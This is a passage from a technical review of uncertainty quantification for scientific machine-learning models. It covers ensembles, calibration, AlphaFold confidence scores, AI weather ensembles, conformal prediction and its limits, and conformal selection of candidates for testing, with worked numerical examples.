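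Ensemble members can also share a bias when the data are perfect. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and a scientist fits straight lines to a million exact measurements spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. Every member converges to the same line, y = x − 1/6, so the disagreement is zero. A Bayesian posterior over the slope and intercept also shrinks onto this line. A variance output fitted along with the line would give a standard deviation of 0.075, the line's typical error between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83 and the true value is 4, so the error is 29 times the stated standard deviation.

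A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, as when a straight line is fitted to x². Theorems about the coverage of Bayesian intervals assume that the model is not misspecified. If it is, more data narrow the posterior around the model's best approximation, and the true value can lie outside the interval. A neural network is flexible enough to fit x² between 0 and 1, but outside the range of the data its predictions depend on its architecture, which the members of an ensemble usually share.

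Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into four sources: randomness in training, a finite dataset, model bias, and distribution shift, meaning differences between the training data and the cases the model is applied to. Ensemble members with the same architecture and training data differ only because of randomness in training. Training each member on a different random sample of the data also captures some of the uncertainty due to the finite dataset. Model bias and distribution shift can go undetected however many members the ensemble has.

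### A comparison on inputs far from the training data

Grefsrud and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on artificial data for which they could calculate the true answer. They generated points in a plane from two overlapping classes, which differed only in how far their points tended to lie from the centre. Most points lay within 30 units of the centre in one dataset and within 20 in the other. The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points.

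The comparison covered six methods. Four used neural networks: a deep ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the class probability. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, a Bayesian method that estimates where the points of each class lie.

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where the training data were dense. But most of the neural methods gave a probability of about 1 with an uncertainty of about 0 on test points far from the centre (80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units away). Evidential deep learning gave noisy probabilities of around 0.9 on one of the datasets. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture model also reported high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training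 set grew.

Neural networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, are usually confident far from the data because they become linear functions of the input there. The raw score then usually grows with distance, which moves the probability toward 0 or 1. This also pushes the disagreement between predictions toward zero, because probabilities with an average of p cannot have a standard deviation above √(p(1 − p)). At an average of 0.99, that limit is 0.1. On one dataset, the networks' confident answers nearly matched the true frequencies in the thinly populated outskirts, but this came from how they extrapolate, not from evidence. Replacing the ReLU units with a bounded type sometimes raised the uncertainty far from the data, but not consistently.

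In a further test, both classes followed the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Evidential deep learning could give 0.5 far from the data, but still with an uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process also failed, because its fitted overall variance shrank towards zero as the data increased, leaving almost no uncertainty anywhere. Only the mixture model gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty. The paper warns against generalizing from three simple datasets, and problems with more input variables may behave differently. Still, the results show that good calibration on ordinary test data is no evidence that a model will flag unfamiliar inputs.

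### Recalibration after training

Users can correct a model's uncertainty without retraining it, by using a calibration set. For a numerical prediction, the simplest correction multiplies every error bar by the same factor. If the errors on the calibration set are typically 1.5 times the stated standard deviation, the factor is 1.5. Temperature scaling, the method from the stress-detection study, does something similar for probabilities. It converts a raw score z into

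$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}},$$

and chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on the calibration set.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the calibration cases by score and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever the success rate would otherwise fall as the score rises. If five cases in that order have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The last two values show the risk with small samples, since two successes are weak evidence for a probability of 1.

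These corrections can reduce only the calibration term of the Brier score, because temperature scaling keeps the candidates in the same order and isotonic regression can only add ties. A correction fitted near the training data would also barely change the outputs of the networks that Grefsrud and colleagues tested. Those networks were already calibrated there, so the best T would be close to 1, and their extreme probabilities far from the training data would remain.

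A correction may also fail on a new population. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted their isotonic curves for ipTM on 1,922 complexes, then applied them to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. The table gives the expected calibration error for three definitions of a good structure.

| Required quality | Original set, raw score | Original set, recalibrated | New set, raw score | New set, old curve |
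|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Medium | 0.196 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| High | 0.443 | 0.012 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

On the new set, the old curve was worse than no correction for two of the three definitions. Labels from the new set solved much of the problem. For the two looser definitions, about 30 labelled complexes were enough to bring the calibration error below the raw score's, and for the high-quality definition even the smallest calibration sets helped. On antibodies, the gains levelled off at roughly 500 to 1,000 labelled models. Many of these models described the same complex, so there were fewer independent cases.

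### What AlphaFold's confidence score promises

AlphaFold's per-residue score, pLDDT, is also a learned error estimate. It predicts a measure called LDDT, which compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* defines a residue's LDDT as the share of its distances to atoms within 15 ångströms in the experimental structure that the prediction reproduces, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the shares at these tolerances are 50, 75, 95 and 100 per cent, the LDDT is 80. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, AlphaFold 2 trains a separate part of the network to predict this number by comparing its output with crystal structures. For a new protein, that part supplies the estimate without an experimental structure.

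Lower pLDDT scores go with larger errors, but a score of 80 is neither an 80 per cent probability of being right nor an error in ångströms. In a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues, the median error was 1.1 ångströms for scores of 80 to 90, 1.5 for scores of 70 to 80, and 3.5 for scores below 70. In those ranges, 22, 33 and 77 per cent of residues were more than 2 ångströms off. AlphaFold's predictions are accurate enough for many practical purposes. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 crystal structures that researchers had solved by experimental methods, probably because the usual computational shortcut had failed. The shortcut worked for 208 of them when it started from AlphaFold's predictions.

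LDDT scores only the distances between nearby atoms, so a high pLDDT does not show that distant parts of a protein are correctly positioned relative to each other. Among residues scoring above 70, Terwilliger and colleagues found a median error of about 0.1 ångströms in the distance between close atoms and 0.7 for atoms about 50 ångströms apart. For pairs of crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, the corresponding differences were 0.1 and 0.4. The side chains, which often determine what a protein binds, were less reliable than the backbone. Of those in residues scoring above 70, 20 per cent differed from the experimental model and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the measured data, compared with 6 and 2 per cent for pairs of crystal structures.

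**Mutations.** *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* compared AlphaFold 3 predictions with crystal structures for 6,967 proteins that differ from a known protein by one amino acid. At the mutated site, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was about 0.55. For the mutations that deformed the protein most, it was about 0.2, even where the pLDDT was high. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict a structure close to the unmutated one. Such a prediction can be right for nearly the whole protein, and so deserve a high score, but miss the one change the biologist wants to study. Predictions were considerably worse for mutants whose exact sequence was absent from the training data, and Boltz-2, a similar model, had the same weakness.

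In a predicted complex, two chains can each have a high pLDDT and still be in the wrong position relative to each other, so AlphaFold reports ipTM separately.

A pLDDT below 50 often, but not always, indicates that a region has no fixed structure. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared predictions for 72 proteins with a database of experimentally determined disorder. AlphaFold 3 predicted order where the database recorded disorder, or the reverse, for 22 per cent of residues. The review *AlphaFold 3* notes that false structures in disordered regions often have a pLDDT well below 50, so users who check the score can discard many of them.

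Errors with high confidence scores are harder to catch. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* examines 32 predictions of a coiled shape for repetitive proteins. A separate program classified eight of these proteins as likely to be disordered, but seven of them had a pLDDT above 70. AlphaFold 3 gave lower scores to such structures. The opposite error also occurs. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes low-scoring regions whose predicted structure is mostly correct.

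### AI weather ensembles

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued ensemble forecasts since 1992. It runs its physics-based model, the IFS, 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. AI models now produce similar ensembles with far less computation. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model, which generates each forecast by gradually removing noise. ECMWF's own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational in July 2025.

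The members of AIFS ENS are not separately trained networks. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* describes them as random draws from one learned distribution. In training, the model produces two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, which start from the same conditions, as *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains. The loss is a version of the CRPS close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-y| + \tfrac{1}{2}|x_2-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|.$$

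The loss is zero if the observed value y lies between the two forecasts. Otherwise it is the distance from y to the nearer forecast. Too little spread raises the loss because both forecasts often fall on the same side of the observation. Too much spread also raises it, because two independent draws sometimes land on the same side and both lie far away. Training optimizes this spread directly, unlike the disagreement in a deep ensemble, but does not guarantee that it will match the errors on future weather.

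*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares 2022 land temperature forecasts from GenCast and Google's newer WeatherNext 2 with those from the IFS ensemble. It uses the IFS both in its raw form and after a standard recalibration, which fits a normal distribution to each location's past forecasts. For three-day forecasts, GenCast improved on the raw IFS's CRPS by 17 per cent, WeatherNext 2 by 25 per cent and the recalibrated IFS by 14 per cent. The raw IFS was overconfident. At short range its spread was only 65 to 70 per cent of its typical error, while the AI ensembles were close to calibrated.

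The paper also examines record heat, meaning temperatures above the local maximum for 1979 to 2017. For forecasts three days ahead, the table shows the ratio of observed records to the number the forecast probabilities implied, and how often a record exceeded every ensemble member.

| Forecast | Observed records per forecast record | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 1.48 | 39–45% |
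| IFS, recalibrated | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |

After recalibration, the forecasts overpredicted records instead of underpredicting them, probably because the normal distribution has the wrong shape for extremes. Earlier studies had found AI models worse than the IFS at predicting records. Wessel and colleagues say this is largely because those studies mostly tested AI models that output a single forecast. Training on squared error makes such a forecast an average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them.

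The results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained about 796,000 local records for 2022. ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the IFS did better for records at some hours. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again beat the IFS, but 50 to 52 per cent of the records exceeded every member of the ensemble, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS. Forecasts that look calibrated on a grid can therefore be much less calibrated at a particular place.

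Wind forecasts show the same problem. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared AIFS ENS with the IFS at 9,246 stations, using forecasts from July to November 2025. Both ensembles were strongly overconfident and scored worse than a baseline made of the last 50 observations at each station. The CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4 per cent worse than that of the IFS. After recalibration on the 60 days preceding each forecast, both systems beat the baseline up to 11 days ahead and the difference between them became small, although some overconfidence remained. ECMWF lists the opposite fault among the known issues of AIFS ENS. For a range of other variables, including the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, the spread is on average larger than the error.

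No theorem bounds how often these ensembles are wrong. Their users rely instead on a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which grows every day and reveals errors in both directions. ECMWF continually monitors its forecasts and publishes the statistics, according to *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Predicted protein structures and new crystals may never be checked this way. In weather, the evidence is weakest for rare extremes and new model versions. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced the version of AIFS ENS that Kocsis and Baran had tested, and they call for new comparisons once enough forecasts are available.

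## Conformal prediction: sets with a coverage theorem

Most scientists who rely on a model have only a few dozen or a few hundred labelled cases to check it on. Conformal prediction uses these calibration cases to turn any model's output into a prediction set, either an interval of values or a list of possible labels, that contains the truth with a chosen probability such as 90 per cent. The coverage theorem holds for any model and any shape of data distribution, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

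### The split conformal algorithm

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n labelled cases held out from training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the method in four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the label y disagrees with the model's output for x. For a numerical prediction f(x), a common score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
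2. Compute the scores of the calibration cases, s₁ to sₙ.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score.
4. For a new input x, put every value y whose score is at most q̂ into the set:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}, \qquad \hat q = s_{(k)}, \quad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose a model predicts how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the best competing mixture of known compounds, so that a crystal at zero or below is stable. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest of the 99 absolute errors is 64 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, every new crystal gets an interval of ± 64 meV around its prediction. The interval for a crystal predicted at 30 meV runs from −34 to 94 meV, so the crystal could be stable or unstable.

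If k is larger than n, no threshold is high enough, so the set must contain every possible value. A finite 90 per cent interval therefore requires at least 9 calibration cases, and a 95 per cent interval at least 19.

### Why the sets contain the truth

The proof of the theorem, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, only involves counting ranks. Training ends before the calibration cases come into use, so one fixed rule produces all 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case. Since the cases are exchangeable, so are the 100 scores, and the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. The set misses the true value exactly when the new score exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score. The new score must then rank between 91st and 100th of the hundred, which has a probability of 10 per cent. In general, if no two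 scores are equal,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Ties can only raise the coverage. If the model had trained on the calibration cases, the new score would rank high too often, and the argument would fail.

### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A laboratory usually has just one calibration set, and its threshold can be too low or too high by chance. If the scores vary continuously, the true coverage follows a known distribution across calibration sets. When the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, this is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. About 95 per cent of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage between 83 and 95 per cent, and 6 per cent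 give less than 85 per cent.

In *On conformal prediction*, John Cherian uses this distribution to examine how much the theorem's correction matters. With 100 calibration errors and a 90 per cent target, the uncorrected rule takes the 90th smallest error as the threshold and the conformal rule takes the 91st. The uncorrected rule covers 89.1 per cent of new cases on average and the conformal rule 90.1 per cent. This one-point gain is small compared with the three-point spread between calibration sets, and it shrinks faster as the calibration set grows, in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Cherian concludes that the correction matters most for high coverage levels and small calibration sets. In his view, split conformal prediction's main contributions are the score and the held-out data.

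*A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* (2026) notes that supporters often cite the theory's validity for calibration samples of any size as an advantage. With nine calibration cases, the 90 per cent guarantee holds on average, but true coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and falls below 80 per cent for 13 per cent of them.

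A scientist can also ask for a guarantee about the calibration set in hand. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives a short proof that the coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2n\gamma^2}$$

over the draw of the calibration set. For 90 per cent sets, 600 calibration cases are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the true coverage is at least 85 per cent. This bound is cautious, since the standard deviation at that size is only 1.2 points. Full conformal prediction, which avoids holding out data by refitting the model for each candidate value of y, cannot offer such a guarantee without stronger assumptions.

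### What the score contributes

Conformal prediction gives valid sets even with a bad model, but the sets are large. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of scores that are pure noise. With 100 possible labels, a 90 per cent set would then contain about 90 labels picked at random, so it would be valid but useless.

The choice of score also determines whether the sets vary in size from case to case. With the absolute error, every interval has the same width. If the model predicts a standard deviation σ(x), the score can be |y − f(x)|/σ(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q̂σ(x). If q̂ is 2.5, a crystal with a σ of 5 meV gets an interval of ± 12.5 meV, and one with a σ of 20 meV gets ± 50 meV. For a calibrated model with normally distributed errors, q̂ would be about 1.64, so a value of 2.5 also means that the predicted standard deviations are about a third too small.

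Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that predicts quantiles. If the model puts the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles at 10 and 30, and q̂ is 4, the interval becomes 6 to 34. If the original intervals were too wide, q̂ is negative and narrows them.

For labels, the simplest score is one minus the probability the model gives the true label. Suppose a model gives four crystal structures probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With a q̂ of 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2, here the first two. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover too few of the hard cases and too many of the easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this imbalance by adding labels from the most to the least likely until their total probability reaches the threshold. If that threshold is 0.9, the set contains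 the first three structures.

### Why coverage for every input is impossible

Suppose half of the new crystals are oxides, for which the model's errors are spread evenly between −20 and 20 meV, and half are intermetallics (compounds of metals), for which they are spread evenly between −80 and 80 meV. With a large calibration set, the 90 per cent threshold for the mixture is 64 meV. Intervals of ±64 meV contain the true value for every oxide but for only 80 per cent of intermetallics. The theorem still holds because average coverage is 90 per cent.

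Conditional coverage would rule this out by requiring, for every input x,

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied how close a method can come to conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. Their main result, as Duchi states it, is that if the inputs vary continuously and a method has conditional coverage of 1 − α for every possible distribution, then at almost every input its interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.

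Finite data contain almost no information about what happens at any one input. Suppose a region around x is so small that it holds one case in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 cases has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none from this region, so the method's output would almost always be the same if the values there were completely different. A method that must guarantee 90 per cent coverage at every input, for every distribution, therefore has to include any given value, however extreme, with a probability of almost 90 per cent. A rule can meet this requirement without looking at the data by returning the whole number line nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise, and every valid method must return an infinite interval at least that often.

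The result does not apply when the input has only a few possible values, each with plenty of labelled cases. It is also unclear whether scientists need the strict form. Cherian asks what is random about an image's label once every pixel is known, and the same question applies to the calculated energy of a fully specified crystal. For a given calibration set, the interval either contains that energy or does not. A materials scientist can instead use coverage among similar crystals, but someone has to decide which crystals count as similar.

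### Coverage within groups

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a procedure that statisticians also call Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group. In the crystal example it gives the following intervals:

| Calibration | Interval for oxides | Interval for intermetallics | Coverage of oxides | Coverage of intermetallics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
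| One threshold | ± 64 meV | ± 64 meV | 100% | 80% |
| One threshold per family | ± 18 meV | ± 72 meV | 90% | 90% |

The oxide predicted at 30 meV now has an interval from 12 to 48 meV, so the scientist can set it aside as unstable. An intermetallic with the same prediction has an interval from −42 to 102 meV, so it could be stable or unstable. The average interval width falls from 128 to 90 meV.

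Calibrating each group separately takes more labelled data. Each group needs 99 cases of its own to bring the standard deviation of its coverage down to 3 percentage points, so 50 groups need about 5,000. A group with fewer than 9 cases gets no finite 90 per cent interval. The same problem arises in classification when each label is its own group, as in plant identification, where a few species account for most photographs and many species have very few. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that existing methods produce either small sets that often omit rare species or extremely large sets that cover them well. The large sets arise partly because a species with 5 calibration photographs gets an infinite threshold, so it appears in every prediction set. If 1,000 species are that rare, every set has at least 1,000 entries.

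Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the marginal guarantee. One of their scores divides the model's probability for a species by how common the species is, so rare species enter the sets more easily. A botanist can then balance set size against coverage of rare species, but has no guarantee for any single species.

Separate calibration also works badly when groups overlap, since a crystal can be an oxide, contain lithium and have a large unit cell. Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by taking the worst case over all the groups that a case belongs to. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a more flexible method, weighted coverage, which Duchi analyses. The scientist chooses d features of the input, such as an indicator for oxides and the number of atoms in the cell. The threshold is no longer one number but a weighted sum of these features, with the weights fitted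 to the calibration scores by quantile regression. The target is that, for every non-negative weighting w built from the features,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}\big] \approx (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[w(X)].$$

If w is 1 for oxides and 0 otherwise, this is coverage among oxides. If w grows with the number of atoms, it is coverage in a population where large cells are correspondingly more common. (A related method, weighted conformal prediction, corrects for a known distribution shift.)

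Duchi proves that the simple version of this, which fits the threshold once on held-out data, comes within about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\mathbb{E}[w(X)]}\cdot\frac{d \ln n}{n}}$$

of the target for all the weightings at once, apart from a constant factor, and that this is essentially the best possible rate. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the error is about three times as large as for the population as a whole, and every added feature increases it further.

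Both approaches need someone to name the groups or features in advance. Posterior conformal prediction finds them in the data. It models the score distribution at each input as a mixture of a few clusters, estimates how strongly the new case belongs to each cluster, and gives more weight to calibration cases from similar clusters. It keeps the marginal guarantee and adds approximate coverage within the clusters, so its value depends on whether the clusters are real and well represented in the calibration set.

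Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, replace the full input with two numbers, the classifier's confidence and a trust score that estimates how far the classifier differs from the best possible one. They aim to improve coverage where a classifier is confident and wrong. On several image datasets, the method generally improved coverage within classes and demographic groups compared with standard conformal prediction.

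No method guarantees conditional coverage, so it helps to measure how far a given method falls short. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a second model to predict which cases the sets will miss. If coverage is 90 per cent everywhere, no such model can do better than a constant forecast of 10 per cent. With the single threshold of 64 meV, a forecast of 0 for oxides and 20 per cent for intermetallics lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. The difference of 0.01 is the mean squared gap between each family's coverage and 90 per cent. In the paper's experiments, this kind of measure gave misleading results less often than earlier ones. The second model can miss differences if its inputs are uninformative or the test cases are too few, so a score of zero does not prove conditional coverage.

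### Recht's objection

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized conformal prediction in a series of posts. *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (Hullman, 2024) summarizes the posts and replies to them. Recht argues that marginal coverage is often not what users want. A doctor with a patient, or a chemist with a molecule, wants to know how likely the set for that case is to contain the true answer, but the theorem gives the procedure's success rate over many calibration sets and many cases. He considers the guarantee misleading because people mistake the algorithm's reliability for the prediction's.

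The confusion can be large when a prediction set contains a single label. A reader of Hullman's post pointed out that people expect a 90 per cent method to be right at least 90 per cent of the time when it returns just one label. Suppose a method returns one label in 60 per cent of cases, and its larger sets always contain the true label. Its overall coverage is 90 per cent even if the single labels are right only 83 per cent of the time. Users are least likely to look further in these single-label cases.

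Recht also complains that researchers care more about having a guarantee than about whether the sets are narrow enough to use. By his account one can get 95 per cent coverage from two data points. For split conformal prediction this is true in a trivial sense, because with two calibration cases the set contains everything. A further objection is that people act on the sets, and their actions change which cases come next, so exchangeability fails. (Recht adds that users who can correct their mistakes later hardly need prediction sets at all.)

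Hullman accepts most of these limitations, and notes that confidence intervals have the same weakness and also depend on assumptions that users usually cannot verify. But because every statement of uncertainty is incomplete, she thinks the way to judge one is to compare the decisions people make with and without it. A doctor can see from a larger set that the model is less sure, and the set may bring to mind a diagnosis that the doctor would have missed. Hullman also thinks that Recht overlooks the methods that calibrate by class or by group. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), she lists as common misconceptions both the belief that conformal prediction can only ever provide marginal coverage and the opposite belief that its sets express uncertainty about an individual patient.

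In *conformal prediction and people*, Hullman (2024) describes her laboratory's test of whether the sets help people. Participants labelled images without help, with a model's top prediction, with its top ten predictions, or with a conformal set built for 95 per cent coverage. On images like those in the training data, the sets offered little advantage over the other displays and lowered accuracy for some kinds of image. On images altered to differ from the training data, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, although the sets averaged 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. These sets still contained the right label 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the top ten and 70 per cent for the top prediction, so the experiment does not show how people fare when the stated coverage is false. Another team reported under Hullman's post that, in a randomized trial,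 people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues prove that prediction sets are the optimal form of uncertainty for people who maximize their value at risk, the payoff they can count on with a chosen probability such as 90 per cent. Their best rule is to choose the action whose worst payoff over the outcomes in the set is highest. Suppose that making a crystal gains 4 units if it is stable and loses 1 if it is not. If the set contains both "stable" and "unstable", the rule is to skip the crystal, even if it has a 60 per cent chance of being stable and making it would gain 2 units on average. That caution suits a doctor choosing a treatment better than a laboratory that screens hundreds of candidates and cares about the total yield. The proof also requires sets that suit the decision, so it does not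 cover every conformal set.

Recht objects that the coverage guarantee averages over calibration sets and over patients or crystals. Cherian's reply, a calculation of how much coverage varies between calibration sets, answers only the first part of this objection, because a few hundred calibration cases make that variation small. Only group-wise methods help with the averaging over patients or crystals, and only for groups that someone can specify or a model can find.

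### The cost of a poor model and of pooled errors

Wide sets often come from a poorly chosen model, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice. PCS-UQ, a method from Bin Yu's group at Berkeley, includes model choice in the uncertainty estimate. It starts with several models, discards those that predict poorly on held-out data, and refits the rest on resampled versions of the training data to see how much their predictions vary. It then scales the resulting intervals to reach the target coverage. In the group's tests, PCS-UQ produced narrower intervals than conformal methods and more often reached the target coverage within subgroups. These results come from particular datasets and don't guarantee coverage for any subgroup. Conformal prediction also allows careful model selection, as long as the selection uses no calibration data. A scientist who tries ten models and keeps the one with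 the narrowest conformal intervals has used the calibration set to choose, so the rank argument no longer applies.

In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) objects to residual pooling, which uses the same collection of past errors for every new case. He says the vast majority of applications do this. He does not dispute the coverage guarantee but argues that pooling also guarantees a loss in logarithmic score that no amount of data or tuning can reduce.

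Information theory shows why the loss is permanent. Let R be the model's error, and suppose that a forecaster uses the pooled distribution p(r) for every input. The best possible forecaster would use p(r|x), the distribution of errors at that input. The log-loss of a numerical forecast is minus the logarithm of the density it gave to the observed value, so the pooled forecaster's average extra loss is

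$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(R \mid X)}{p(R)}\right] = I(X;R),$$

the mutual information between the input and the error. It is zero only if the errors have the same distribution everywhere. More calibration data give a better estimate of p(r), which is the wrong distribution for both oxides and intermetallics.

In the crystal example, the pooled density is 0.0156 per meV for errors of up to 20 meV and 0.0031 for larger ones. The correct density is 0.025 for oxides and 0.00625 for intermetallics. The pooled forecast's extra loss is 0.47 for oxides and 0.29 for intermetallics, or 0.38 on average. In the geometric mean, the pooled forecast therefore gives the observed energy about two-thirds of the density that the correct family's forecast would.

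The loss comes from pooling, not from the coverage theorem. Separate thresholds for the two families remove it here. Dividing each error by the typical error of its family also works, because the scaled errors then have the same distribution for both. In practice nobody knows the error distribution at each input exactly, and a score built on a poor estimate of σ(x) can remove only part of the loss. Pooled errors may be good enough for a scientist who needs one interval with 90 per cent coverage over a large batch of similar crystals. They are less suitable for ranking candidates by their probability of being stable, because they give an oxide and an intermetallic with the same predicted energy the same probability. At a predicted energy of 30 meV, the oxide cannot be stable, while the intermetallic has a 31 per cent chance.

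## Choosing candidates to test while limiting false leads

A laboratory with a 90 per cent prediction interval for each of 10,000 crystals will usually make only the hundred or so that look best. The intervals contain the true value for 90 per cent of the 10,000, but often for a much smaller share of the hundred. A crystal can rank near the top because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so overestimates are especially common among the top-ranked crystals. Conformal selection chooses the shortlist so that the expected share of false leads stays below a set level.

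### Why errors collect on a shortlist

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the true values. An interval of ± 1.645 around each prediction then contains the true value for 90 per cent of candidates. About 2 per cent of candidates have a prediction of 3 or more. Candidates with a prediction of 3 have an average true value of only 1.5, because true values near 3 are rare and a prediction that high usually includes a positive error. The interval around 3, from about 1.4 to 4.6, contains the true value for only 58 per cent of these candidates.

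Prediction sets for labels have the same weakness. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) used a library of 41,127 molecules already tested for activity against HIV, of which about 3 per cent were active. The paper built 90 per cent conformal sets for the test molecules, and each set contained either both labels or only "active". About 10 per cent of molecules got only "active", and about 80 per cent of these were in fact inactive. Even if they had included every active molecule, about two-thirds would have been inactive. Coverage over the whole library was still almost exactly 90 per cent, because a set with both labels is never wrong. At 99 per cent coverage, more than 35 per cent of the molecules labelled only "active" were still inactive.

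### How conformal selection works

The method of Jin and Candès takes a trained model f, n calibration items with known values, m candidates, a cutoff c that a candidate's value must exceed to be worth testing, and a target false discovery rate q set by the user.

1. For each candidate j, the null hypothesis is that its unknown value Y_j is at most c. Rejecting the hypothesis puts the candidate on the shortlist.
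2. The conformal p-value counts the known failures (calibration items with a value of at most c) whose predictions are at least as high as the candidate's:

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : Y_i \le c,\ f(X_i) \ge f(X_j)\}}{n+1}.$$

3. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m.
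4. The shortlist consists of the k candidates with the smallest p-values, or is empty if no k qualifies.

This is the version that found the most good candidates in their simulations. (They also multiplied the 1, plus the number of any ties, by a random number between 0 and 1, so all their p-values were somewhat smaller than this formula gives.)

Suppose a chemist has 999 calibration items and 1,000 candidates from the same library, and sets q to 10 per cent. The table shows the test for four possible list lengths.

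| List length k | Known failures scoring at least as high as the k-th candidate | p-value | Limit qk/m | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | No |
| 30 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 50 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 80 | 9 | 0.010 | 0.008 | No |

Four of the 999 calibration items are failures that score at least as high as the 50th candidate. The 1,000 candidates come from the same library, so about 5 of them should also be failures with scores that high, which is 10 per cent of the top 50. The method selects the longest list for which this estimate does not exceed the target, so it selects the top 50 if no longer list qualifies.

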